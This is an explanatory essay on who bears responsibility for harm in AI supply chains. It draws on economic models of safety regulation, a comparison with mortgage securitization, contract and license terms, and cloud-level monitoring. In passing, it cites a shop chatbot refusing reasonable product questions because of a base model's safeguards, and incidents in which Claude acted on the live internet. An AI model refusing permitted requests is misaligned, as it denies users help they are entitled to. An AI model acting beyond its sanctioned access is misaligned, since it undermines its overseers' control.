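Adding companies makes a warning less likely, even though more of them could give one. In this version, the chance that no company gives a warning never exceeds 25 percent, because each company's stake stays the same however many there are. But if the companies share one fixed loss, each one's stake shrinks as the group grows. If the loss is 20 and a warning costs 1, two companies have 10 each at stake, and the chance that neither gives a warning is 1 percent. The chance that no company gives a warning rises to 18 percent with five companies and 46 percent with ten. With twenty, each has only 1 at stake, so no company gains by giving a warning.

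These percentages should not be taken as forecasts. Laboratory experiments have not borne out the prediction that larger groups fail more often, and *Let George Do It* observes that large groups that have overcome free riding are easy to find. The game also has other stable outcomes, in which one particular company always gives the warning and the rest rely on it. Companies usually need some coordination to reach one of these outcomes. A law or contract that names the company responsible for warning would provide that coordination, much as Thompson wanted organizations to appoint someone in advance to watch over their structure.

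### When the model developer moves first

The companies in these examples act at the same time, but in a supply chain the developer finishes its model before anyone adapts it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, modeled that sequence with a general-purpose developer and a fine-tuner, which they call a specialist. The two first bargain over how to divide the revenue, then the developer decides how good to make the model, and then the fine-tuner decides how much to improve it. In their example, the developer bargains for 80 percent of the revenue and brings performance to 21, and the fine-tuner raises it to 25. Revenue is 25, of which the developer gets 20 and the fine-tuner gets 5. Some fine-tuners improve the model, some sell it unchanged, and others stay out of the market.

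That model covers only performance. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds safety and a regulator, who moves first and sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both. In this model, a weak minimum imposed on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rule.

The simplest version, in which the companies choose only the level of safety, shows why. Let g be the level of safety when the developer has finished and f the final level after the specialist's work. Customers pay more for a safer product, and revenue is set equal to f, which the two companies split equally. Each company pays the square of the improvement it makes, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost. The developer's profit is therefore f/2 − g², and the specialist's is f/2 − (f − g)².

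With no rule, the specialist improves safety by 0.25 whatever level it starts from, because beyond that point the extra cost exceeds its half of the extra revenue. The developer knows that the specialist won't make up for any safety the developer leaves out, and that a less safe product will sell for less. It therefore contributes 0.25 of its own, and final safety is 0.50.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product was already safer than that, but the requirement lets the developer stop all its safety work, because the specialist must then raise safety from zero to 0.49 by itself. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it stays in the market. The developer loses a little revenue but saves the whole cost of its safety work. The same formulas give the results for other rules.

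| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

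In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and the lowest ones in that range reduce it most, by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing, so it carries on as before.

The last row is better than the first for both companies and for safety, but a voluntary agreement to reach it would not hold. Once the developer has done its part, the specialist earns more by adding its usual 0.25 than by adding the 0.50 it promised. Regulating both companies makes the promise binding. A strict rule for the specialist alone produces the same level of safety in this example, but the developer then takes all the profit and the specialist is only just willing to stay in business. The case against regulating only downstream companies is therefore strongest when the rule for them is weak.

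Laufer and colleagues proved that a backfiring rule exists for any split of the revenue in which both companies get a share. A wider range of rules backfires when the developer has the larger share. In a June 2025 revision, they extended the proof to companies that invest in performance as well as safety. They also found that backfiring can occur when both companies face a minimum, but not when only the developer does.

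The model concerns safety requirements, and Laufer wrote in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that it does not show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. But if courts applied a negligence standard only to hospitals, it would resemble a minimum safety requirement for the specialist, because a hospital that met the standard would owe nothing. If the standard were undemanding, the developer might respond as it would to a low minimum.

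### Where newer models disagree

A minimum safety level does not backfire in every model of the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing firms. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety training, each firm negotiates an access fee and adds safety training of its own, and then the firms compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, so they will pay more for a safer AI model. Under these assumptions, a minimum safety level never reduces total investment in safety, though a very strict one may drive companies out of the market.

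Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler cost assumptions and its lack of competition among downstream firms. Two details seem especially important. In Tsoy's model, each firm raises safety to a target it would choose anyway, so a legal minimum below that target changes nothing, whereas the specialist in the earlier model adds the same amount of safety whatever the starting level. Tsoy's developer also negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, so it earns less if it has done less of that work. Whether a weak rule backfires in practice may therefore depend on whether customers can judge a base model's safety before agreeing on a price.

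In Tsoy's model, the developer still tends to spend too little on safety. Its safety work benefits every firm that uses its AI model, but the developer gets only part of that benefit through bargaining. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety work, but they negotiate separately. Competition, however, generally leads the firms themselves to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits.

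Tsoy also considers a law that moves part of the firms' existing liability to the developer. The developer raises its fees to cover the expected cost, and neither the investment in safety nor anyone's profit changes. This differs from the hospital example, where the outcome depended on how liability was divided, because Tsoy lets the developer and each firm bargain over the firm's safety spending as well as the fee. If the three companies in the hospital example could write and enforce a contract requiring each to spend its $4 million, they would split the $15 million gain and the division of liability would not matter. The original problem returns when they cannot observe one another's precautions. In Tsoy's model, adding new liability instead of moving existing liability increases safety spending as long as more spending can prevent most of the accidents in question.

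De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare holding the developer liable with holding the operator liable when an AI system confidently gives false answers. They conclude that operator liability can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology does. In the hospital example, that would favor making the hospital liable if pharmacists can catch wrong doses, but not if they would approve whatever appears on the screen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a broader rule from the economics of accidents, that any party able to reduce the harm will do too little if it faces no liability. In its example, a human supervisor answers for approving the last step, while the designer of the memory system that caused the error does not.

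All these models leave out a lot. Laufer and colleagues include no injured third parties, and their companies invest in safety only because customers pay for it. Their specialist cannot make the model less safe, though they acknowledge that real fine-tuning sometimes removes the developer's safeguards. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. Courts also do not make companies pay for all the harm they cause. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault, uses the common rule that a victim who is 70 percent to blame for a $100,000 loss can recover at most $30,000 from all the defendants together.

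The models fit catastrophic harm least well. Tsoy excludes it and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. The hospital example assumes we know that a precaution removes a 1 percent chance of a $900 million loss, but nobody has records from which to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The example also assumes that the companies could pay the $900 million.

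## How contracts pass risk down the chain, in mortgage finance and in AI

The three companies in the hospital example could promise one another to spend $4 million each on precautions, and then it would not matter how they divided the loss. But most commercial contracts only settle who pays when things go wrong. American mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis shows how people can become less careful when a chain of such contracts moves a risk away from those best placed to judge it. It is far better documented than anything in AI, because lenders kept records of millions of loans and how they turned out.

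### A subprime loan and the companies that handled it

Suppose that in 2006 someone with a poor credit record applies for a $200,000 mortgage and states an income without proving it. A broker takes the application to a lender, which makes the loan and sells it within weeks to an investment bank. In a process called securitization, the bank pools the loan with thousands of others and sells bonds that pay investors out of the borrowers' monthly payments. The bank divides the bonds into layers called tranches. Losses reach the bottom tranche first, so a rating agency can give the top tranche its best grade even though many of the loans are risky.

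| Party | What it earned | What it could still lose after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | A commission when the loan closed | Almost nothing |
| Lender | Fees and the profit on selling the loan | The cost of buying back loans that broke its promises, and any part of the pool it kept |
| Arranging bank | Fees for creating and selling the bonds | Tranches it kept, loans it had not yet sold, and lawsuits from buyers |
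| Rating agency | A fee from the bank whose bonds it rated | Its reputation |
| Investor | Interest | Its investment |

The broker and the lender knew the borrower but had little at stake after the sale, while the investor, who had a great deal at stake, knew only a few numbers about the borrower. This arrangement became the normal way to finance a subprime loan. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010) reports that lenders securitized less than 30 percent of subprime lending by value in 1995 and more than 80 percent in 2006.

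### Whether lenders checked less carefully

It is hard to show that selling loans made lenders careless, because the loans they sell may differ from the ones they keep. Keys and colleagues avoided this problem by using a credit-score cutoff. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, warned against lending to people with scores below 620. Private investors in subprime loans adopted the same cutoff as a rule of thumb. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are practically the same risk, but a lender could sell the second borrower's loan much more easily.

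The researchers examined more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little documentation, investors bought about twice as many with credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 were more likely to default within two years, although they should have been very slightly safer. The difference was between half a percentage point and just over one, or 10 to 25 percent of the average default rate of 5 percent. Neither interest rates nor the size of the loan relative to the price of the house jumped at 620.

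Investors bought loans based on the borrower's credit score and the loan's terms. A lender who expected to sell a loan gained little by finding out whether the borrower's job was secure, because no buyer would pay more for that information. One subprime lender, Advantage Mortgage, stated on its website that every loan to a borrower with a credit score below 620 went through a second review.

Two more comparisons support this explanation. For borrowers who fully documented their income, the cutoff was 600, and again about twice as many loans went to investors just above it as just below. But defaults did not differ significantly, presumably because everyone could already see from the paperwork what a careful lender would have found out. The second comparison uses laws against predatory lending that New Jersey passed in 2002 and Georgia in 2003, which made loans harder to securitize. While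 the states enforced them strictly, the jump in lending at 620 and the gap in defaults both shrank. Both returned soon after the repeal.

In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig fitted a statistical model of default to loans from the years when securitization was less common, then applied it to loans from the years when securitization was widespread. The model predicted too few defaults, particularly among borrowers with low credit scores and little documentation, because lenders were now doing less checking behind the same reported numbers.

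Other economists disputed the 620 study. In a wider sample, they found the same jumps in lending and defaults at 620 but no jump in the share of loans that lenders sold, which suggests that lenders were using 620 as their own screening rule. The original researchers replied that this sample mixed loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A follow-up, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012), included loans that banks had kept and again found weaker screening among subprime loans with little documentation.

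The effect is probably real but narrow, and an extra percentage point of defaults would not have brought down the banking system. But the study compares loans that were easy to sell with loans that were somewhat harder to sell, so it cannot show how carefully lenders would have checked if they had expected to keep every loan for thirty years.

### Why promises to buy back bad loans failed

Investors had some protection against careless lenders. A lender that sold a loan promised that the loan met certain standards, for instance that the borrower meant to live in the house, and agreed to buy the loan back if the promise proved false. The promise did not cover losses when an honest borrower could not pay.

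This arrangement may have worked well enough for isolated mistakes. But when house prices fell, investors' demands that lenders take back loans arrived together, and the lenders' promises to do so lost much of their value. A lender with $100 million of its own capital might have sold $10 billion of loans. If it had to take back $400 million of them at full price when they were worth half that, it would lose $200 million, twice its capital, and go bankrupt. New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007 after its banks cut off its credit and buyers demanded that it take back loans.

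Investors and the government then turned to the large banks. JPMorgan Chase agreed to a $13 billion settlement over mortgage securities in 2013, and Bank of America agreed to one of $16.65 billion in 2014. Much of the conduct had taken place at Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, which JPMorgan bought in 2008, and at Countrywide and Merrill Lynch, which Bank of America bought in 2008 and early 2009. Shareholders of the surviving banks therefore bore most of the cost, more than five years after most of the loans were made.

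Prosecutors brought very few cases against senior people at large banks. The best-known prison sentence was that of Kareem Serageldin, a senior trader at Credit Suisse, who received 30 months in 2013 for hiding losses on mortgage bonds, not for making or packaging bad loans.

*Shareholders, Supervisors, and Stakeholders* (Sardo and Lockwood, 2022) cites a British survey in which 65 percent of respondents held banks and investment companies most responsible for the trouble in world markets. But a criminal conviction requires a specific person and offense. Under one American legal doctrine, executives can be guilty of a company's crime if they had the authority to prevent it and knew or should have known about it. In 2014 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, called for expanding it so that top executives could not keep the rewards of excessive risks without bearing responsibility for them.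 However, as Sardo and Lockwood point out, the doctrine applies only where the company has broken a law, and much of the risk-taking before 2008 was legal.

Congress tried to restore the seller's stake instead. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires whoever assembles a securitization to keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk. It exempts "qualified residential mortgages," which regulators in 2014 defined broadly enough to cover most new home loans. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's guarantees also count as retained risk. The exemptions still provide some protection against careless screening, because a qualifying lender has to verify the borrower's income, and the 620 study found careless screening only where lenders had not verified it.

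A 5 percent stake also works better than the hospital example suggests, even though a third of the loss was too little there, because the company can choose to hold the bottom tranche. It then bears every dollar of loss until the tranche is gone, so it has a good reason to prevent ordinary defaults but no further reason to prevent a collapse that wipes out much more than 5 percent.

### Curran's argument and the banks that failed

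Beck had applied organized irresponsibility to finance in general terms, and the sociologist Dean Curran developed the idea. According to a review published by LSE, Curran's 2016 book *Risk, Power and Inequality in the 21st Century* reworked Beck's theory to show that, contrary to Beck's own view, manufactured risks such as the 2008 crisis deepen class inequality. *Between Marx and Foucault* (2018), also by Curran, described organized irresponsibility as a form of power held by people who control enough of a harmful activity to profit from it but too little to be held individually responsible for the damage.

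Each bank had enough control over its own deals to profit from them, but none controlled the whole mortgage market. Banks could therefore disown the crash, because the damage came from the interaction of all their deals. In Curran's account, the main beneficiaries are the owners and elite workers of financial and other corporations. Honegger, Neckel and Magnin, in *A strukturált felelőtlenség*, paid more attention to what bankers said after the crisis, and called the result a "shunting yard of responsibilities."

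This account doesn't explain why many of the firms that made and packaged the loans kept large exposures to them and failed. New Century went bankrupt, and Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed while holding huge amounts of mortgage debt. If they had known how bad the loans were, they would have sold everything they could. They more likely believed, as investors did, that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once.

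This reply refutes the crude story that banks knowingly sold bad loans to innocent buyers. It also counts against Curran's claim about owners, since Lehman's shareholders lost nearly everything. It is a much weaker objection to his claim about elite workers, because brokers and traders who had collected commissions and bonuses in 2004 and 2005 generally did not have to return them in 2008, even if the firm that paid them no longer existed.

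### The standard contracts in AI

A mortgage lender made promises to the company that bought its loans, whereas in AI the buyer makes most of the promises to the seller. The standard terms in the table below come from several layers of the supply chain. AWS (2026) rents out computing power. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's services agreement apply to businesses that build on their models. The Apache License 2.0 covers software and models that anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found it on 223 of the top 500 open models, far more than any other permissive license. Replit, whose terms Treude (2026) quotes in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, is an application that writes software for its users.

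| Terms | Promise about quality | Most the supplier owes the customer | Outside claims the supplier covers | Outside claims the customer covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, June 2026 | None | 12 months' fees for the service involved | Intellectual property | Any claim about the customer's use |
| Anthropic, commercial | None | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property | Claims about the customer's data, or about use that breaks the rules |
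| OpenAI, May 2025 | The service will match its documentation | 12 months' fees, unless grossly negligent or worse | Intellectual property | Claims about the customer's applications or content, or about use that breaks the agreement |
| Apache License 2.0 | None | Nothing, unless the law requires it | None | Only those arising from a warranty the customer chose to give others |
| Replit, August 2025 | None about accuracy | Disclaims liability for accuracy | None quoted | Any loss to Replit from the customer's use |

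OpenAI has since replaced its May 2025 agreement. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an archived record, shows a version dated January 1, 2026 with the same 12-month cap. Large customers can negotiate their own terms, which they seldom publish, so the standard contracts are better evidence of the terms small companies accept than of those a bank or a government accepts.

The caps are low compared with what an error might cost. A customer that paid AWS $200,000 for a service over the past year can recover at most $200,000, even if a failure of that service costs the customer $50 million. All three companies also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, with some exceptions. Anthropic's limits apply to claims for negligence and strict liability as well as breach of contract.

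The caps in all three agreements do not apply to indemnities, which are promises to bear another party's legal losses. This helps customers facing copyright suits, because AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI all promise to pay for certain intellectual property claims. However, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude copyright claims over an output if the customer switched off or ignored OpenAI's safety features, or combined the output with someone else's product. The larger gap is that none of the three companies promises to pay if its product injures someone.

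Customers promise much more in return. AWS's customers have to cover any outside claim about their use of the service, and the clause has no exception for AWS's own negligence. According to AWS's *Recent changes*, the company added a reference to limits in the applicable law in September 2025. Those limits could matter because many courts will not make one company pay for another's negligence unless the contract says so very clearly. Customers must also pay AWS's hourly rates for the time its staff spend answering subpoenas connected with such claims.

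Anthropic asks less of its customers than OpenAI does. They have to cover claims related to the data they submit or to use that violates Anthropic's policies, and they owe nothing to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, willful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of contract. That list does not include negligence. The data clause could also be broad. A dosing system works from patient records that the hospital submits, so Anthropic could argue that any claim over a wrong dose is related to those records. OpenAI would not need that argument, because its customers have to cover any claim related to the applications they build, even if they broke no rule.

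Restrictions on use are therefore partly rules about who pays. OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and it tells customers of its separate healthcare product to verify the information and not to rely mainly on the output when making decisions about a patient. A hospital that acted on dose recommendations without a pharmacist's check would have ignored that instruction. OpenAI also makes users responsible for what agents do on their behalf and for supervising those agents in proportion to the possible consequences. The Apache license contains no restrictions on use.

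### Following a $1 billion loss through the contracts

Suppose the hospital group buys its dosing system from a start-up. The start-up builds on a developer's model under OpenAI's 2025 terms and rents servers under AWS's terms. The start-up's contract with the hospital group limits the start-up's liability to a year's fees and requires the hospital group to cover any claim that arises from using the product, much as Replit's terms do with its users. Over the past year, the hospital group paid the start-up $3 million, and the start-up paid $2 million to the developer and $1 million to the cloud company. The system then causes $1 billion of harm to patients. The hospital group can pay $150 million, including insurance, and the start-up can pay $10 million.

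If the patients win only against the hospital, they collect $150 million. The hospital can recover at most $3 million from the start-up, and the start-up can recover at most $3 million in total from the developer and the cloud company. So about 0.3 percent of the loss moves up the chain, and the patients are roughly $850 million short. The start-up could recover more than the developer's cap by proving gross negligence, but that is much harder to prove than ordinary negligence.

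The patients did not sign any of these contracts, so the caps do not bind them. If a court holds the developer liable for the full $1 billion, the patients can collect all of it from the developer. The developer then demands that amount from the start-up, because the claim concerns the start-up's application and indemnities have no cap. The start-up has $10 million and its own indemnity from the hospital, and the hospital can pay $150 million. Even if all of that money reached the developer, it would recover $160 million and bear the other $840 million itself.

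The contracts therefore shift the whole loss to the hospital on paper but at most 15 percent of it in practice. The indemnity protecting the developer has the same weakness as a promise to buy back bad loans, because it comes from a small company that the disaster would bankrupt. The cloud company that rented out the machines used to train the model is much better protected. If the patients sued it, AWS's standard terms would require the developer to indemnify it, and the developer might have billions.

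The hospital never agreed to the developer's terms either. If its state's law allows, it could ask a court to make the developer pay a share based on fault, and the developer's liability cap would not apply unless the hospital's contract with the start-up also protected the start-up's suppliers. The developer would then demand reimbursement from the start-up, which would demand it from the hospital. The litigation would take years, and who finally paid would depend mostly on who still had money.

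The indemnities work much better for small accidents. If the loss is $5 million, the start-up can pay all of it and the developer pays nothing, but the developer may have to bear most of an extreme loss. The 5 percent rule in mortgage finance does the reverse, because a company that keeps the bottom tranche bears ordinary losses and escapes most of an extreme one. The AI developer therefore still has some reason to prevent a catastrophe, but it avoids the regular small payments that might have helped it find where its model was failing.

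Mortgage contracts could do more to limit who recovered what, because most of the people who lost money on the bonds had bought them and were bound by their terms. Workers who lost their jobs in the recession had not agreed to those terms, but they had no claim either, because courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses to people who have no contract with the defendant and have suffered no injury or property damage. Injured patients do not face this obstacle, but victims of an AI disaster that caused only financial losses, such as a long failure of payment systems, might well face it.

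People harmed by an AI product they use themselves are also less able to recover damages than third parties, because they have usually accepted its terms. Treude quotes a clause in Anthropic's consumer terms that limits the company's total liability to the greater of what the customer paid and $100. A court may refuse to enforce such a clause in a case of serious injury, and European law in particular overrides many such clauses.

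### Duties that users cannot carry out

Other AI companies' terms follow much the same pattern. Treude compared 14 documents from nine providers of AI coding tools. The providers generally gave users the rights to the output and made them responsible for checking it, though the indemnities and liability caps varied. Treude mainly objects that the documents treat an agent's actions as the user's own, however little the user was involved. That is reasonable when a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it, but much less so when an agent changes hundreds of files overnight.

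*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms that European consumers accept for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek. Two people separately annotated each service's terms using 59 questions, and a third helped them settle their differences. All six companies disclaimed warranties, gave no assurance of accuracy, and reserved the right to change the service without notice. They also made users responsible for ensuring that outputs met the company's rules, but gave them no information about how the model works and no control over it. The researchers concluded that consumers have duties they cannot fulfill without breaking the terms.

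The companies have some justification for making customers responsible for checks that only the customer can carry out. A model developer cannot know that a customer's patients have kidney disease, but the customer can have a pharmacist check the dose. This is also the recommended allocation in De Chiara and colleagues' model when operators actually monitor the system. The argument does not extend to flaws that only the developer could find. Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms both prohibit reverse engineering, so a customer that reverse-engineered the model to look for such a flaw would risk breaching the contract, and a breach could make it liable for the developer's legal costs.

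### License conditions that disappear

A company that sells access to a model can suspend a customer that breaks its rules, but a developer that publishes its weights has only the license to rely on. Most of these licenses do not try to control what people do with the model. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 61.4 percent of the top 500 open models have permissive licenses. The standard open-source definition forbids a license from restricting the fields in which people use the work, so the traditional open-source licenses among them cannot ban weapons research, for example.

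Some developers do write such bans into their licenses, but the bans rarely get passed far down the supply chain. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the licenses of about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub, where programmers publish their code, for software that used some 9,000 of the most popular models. They found about 136,000 projects and checked that each one ran the model rather than just mentioning it.

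In 35.5 percent of cases where an application was built on a model, the application had a permissive license that dropped the model's restrictions. When a model had a license written specially for AI, which often prohibits particular uses, the application kept that type of license only 0.4 percent of the time. For licenses that prohibit commercial use, the figure was 6.7 percent.

Despite these figures, the restrictions may still have had legal force, because a programmer can put a permissive license on their own code while the model inside it remains under its original terms. But Jewitt and colleagues found that AI licenses commonly require an application to include those terms, so leaving them out is often a violation. It also means the next user can't learn about the restrictions from the application's license. Most of this looks like carelessness. The researchers built a program that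 could suggest a compatible license for 86.4 percent of the conflicts in applications, so most of the programmers could probably have complied without giving up the model.

Restrictions also disappear earlier, when people adapt one model to make another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that licenses tend to change from restrictive to permissive along these lines of descent. More permissive licenses tended to replace Google's Gemma license and Meta's Llama licenses, among others. The study attributes this to pressure for openness outweighing the fear of legal enforcement.

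That fear may be small for good reason. If copyright protects a model's weights, the developer can sue anyone who copies them outside the license. Otherwise, the license is only a contract and binds only the people who accepted it. Courts have not settled the question, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* calls protection unlikely, because copyright requires a human author. Without that protection, a company that received the model from someone who had dropped the license might owe the original developer nothing.

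When a use restriction isn't passed down the chain, it matters to victims mainly as evidence. If a company uses an open model for something the developer prohibited, the developer will cite the prohibition to show that it took reasonable care. A court should give the prohibition less weight if the developer knew that hardly any applications pass such restrictions on.

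## What each company in the chain can and cannot know

Negligence depends partly on what a company knew, or should have known, about a danger. In AI, most companies know their own suppliers and customers but very little about anyone beyond them. Some of this ignorance comes from the technology, some comes from the way companies divide up work, and some of it benefits the companies.

### The accountability horizon

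*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) attributes companies' limited knowledge of the chain to the way they now build software. A company often connects its product to services that other companies run on their own machines. It sends data to a service and gets a result back without seeing how the result was produced. Even a home thermostat may depend on data from a national weather service, which collects readings from thermometers that other people own.

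The companies involved can also change from one use to the next. In one of the paper's examples, software that detects a face in a video sends the face to a separate service to identify the person, and the answer may trigger an alert in a third system. If no face appears, the other two services do not run. A list of suppliers drawn up in advance may therefore not show who contributed to a particular result.

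Cobbe and colleagues think a company can generally identify those it deals with directly, and perhaps those one step further on, which puts its accountability horizon only a step or two away. For example, one software company built Amazon's facial recognition into exam-monitoring software that it sold to universities. Amazon could easily identify the software company, but the universities were one step further away and the students two.

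Risks are hard to assess because developers and users each hold only part of the necessary knowledge. A company that cannot tell whom its product might harm also does not know which records to keep for them.

National borders add to the difficulty. Developers often hire contractors whose workers in poorer countries clean and label data. Cobbe and colleagues see this as a way for companies to place each activity where the law makes it cheapest and least risky. Some European and Californian laws are meant to apply abroad, but a court in Paris may still struggle to get documents from a labeling contractor in Nairobi.

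The limits on what each company knows in ordinary business are not permanent. Hugging Face and OpenAI overcame them by comparing what they knew, but they had no reason to do so until after the break-in.

### Why engineers see harm as someone else's job

Many engineers regard this limited view as a sensible division of work. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people, all but one of them men, who build AI systems in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as university researchers and open-source contributors.

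The participants agreed that AI systems could do harm, but almost always thought that preventing it was a job for someone outside their own team. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment, and said he did not know how he could have stopped a customer's pipe from becoming a gun barrel. Another had built a translation demo from ready-made parts. He did not take full responsibility for the software framework he had used, and he thought the client who deployed the final service should answer for any bias in it.

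People closer to the user also passed responsibility on. The technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defense clients said program managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects." His company was changing its procedures to keep him out of those conversations altogether.

Widder and Nafus trace these attitudes to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that programmers can use without knowing what is inside them. Programmers have worked this way since the 1970s because it lets them change one part of a large program without understanding the rest. But they also learn to treat a customer's purposes as something they don't need to know about. This habit grows stronger as a company gains customers. One participant knew all his clients and was confident that none of them did harm, but he expected to lose track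 once there were 10,000.

A few participants did look further. One woman's client wanted software to track the movements of garment workers. She watched the client's videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realized the system would report them for resting. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. Nearly half the participants mentioned privacy laws or similar rules, which gave them an accepted way to discuss at least one kind of harm at work.

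The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and 27 interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are. The study also did not connect the attitudes to any accident. But it suggests that people in a supply chain can end up ignorant even when no one conceals anything. The engineer with the translation demo, for instance, seemed to be saying what he believed rather than making excuses.

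Companies can pass responsibility along in the same way. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analyzes who in an AI supply chain can stop a harm, correct it, compensate for it or prevent it. In one example, a shop's chatbot refuses reasonable questions about cleaning products or BB guns because of the base model's safeguards. The shop could blame the model's developer, and the developer could blame the vendor that built the chatbot. Both accusations are plausible because no company can inspect the others' work.

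Hopkins and colleagues call the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which an injured person may go from one support desk to the next without getting help. They analyzed companies' roles rather than counting complaints, so their work shows how companies can come to blame each other but not how often they do.

### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies know who all their customers are but know little about what those customers are building. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used interviews and published privacy policies to find out what these companies record.

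| Information | Does the cloud company collect it? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, place of login | Yes | Who the customer is, unless the details are false |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the customer is probably training a model or running one |
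| How busy each chip is | Some companies do | The same, more precisely |
| The customer's code and data | No | What the model has learned and what it is for |

Billing records alone are enough to calculate the most computation a customer could have done on rented chips, and customers can hardly falsify them. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days and each can perform at most 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the customer can perform at most about 8 × 10²⁵ calculations on them. This limits the size of any model it could train there.

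Large training runs are also recognizable because tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange little data with the internet. In one experiment, software given only technical measurements of this kind could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that real data centers are more varied than the experiment, and that a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer could also try to avoid detection by splitting the work between several cloud companies.

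None of these records show whether a model recommends drug doses or helps to design poisons, or whether anyone tested it. The method is also designed to exclude small jobs, such as adapting a model for one hospital group. A cloud company could therefore credibly say that it knew nothing about the dosing system. That defense would be weaker if a customer had used the company's machines to train one of the world's largest models.

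Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, much as banks do in policing money laundering. The cloud companies would verify who their largest customers are, keep records, check what those customers say about their training runs, and cut off any that break the rules. After an accident, the records could help investigators find out who had trained the model.

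In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed narrower rules that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The companies would not have to report what American customers trained. The identity checks go back to an order that President Trump signed in January 2021. The reporting requirement relied on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so that part of the proposal lost its basis. The draft rules bind nobody until the department issues a final version.

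### What developers, fine-tuners and hospitals can see

A developer that sells access to its model through its own servers can see what customers' programs send to the model and what it returns, unless the developer has agreed not to keep or read that traffic. It might notice that a customer often asks about kidney patients, but it cannot see whether a pharmacist checks the answers. A developer can also miss things in the records it has. Anthropic's search of 141,000 transcripts missed one of the incidents in which Claude had acted on the live internet.

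Developers that publish their weights see much less. Anyone can copy the files and run the model privately, and the developer receives none of the traffic. When Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own machines to analyze the July break-in, the model's developer could not see that work. A developer can count downloads of its model, but it cannot tell whether a particular copy is being used for a student's homework or in a hospital.

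Fine-tuners can examine those files but seldom know what data the developer used to produce them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its data and training code along with the weights, which shows that full disclosure is possible.

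A company that fine-tunes a model cannot work backward from the model to its training data. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) compares the mix of AI components to a blended soup, because different components can produce the same behavior. A company adapting a model to recommend doses may therefore never find out whether the model's pharmacology came from current guidelines or old internet forums.

A fine-tuner can rely only partly on the developer's published test scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that no developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the answers to a medical exam can do well on it and still fail with a new patient. The fine-tuner's training may also have changed the model in ways the developer never tested.

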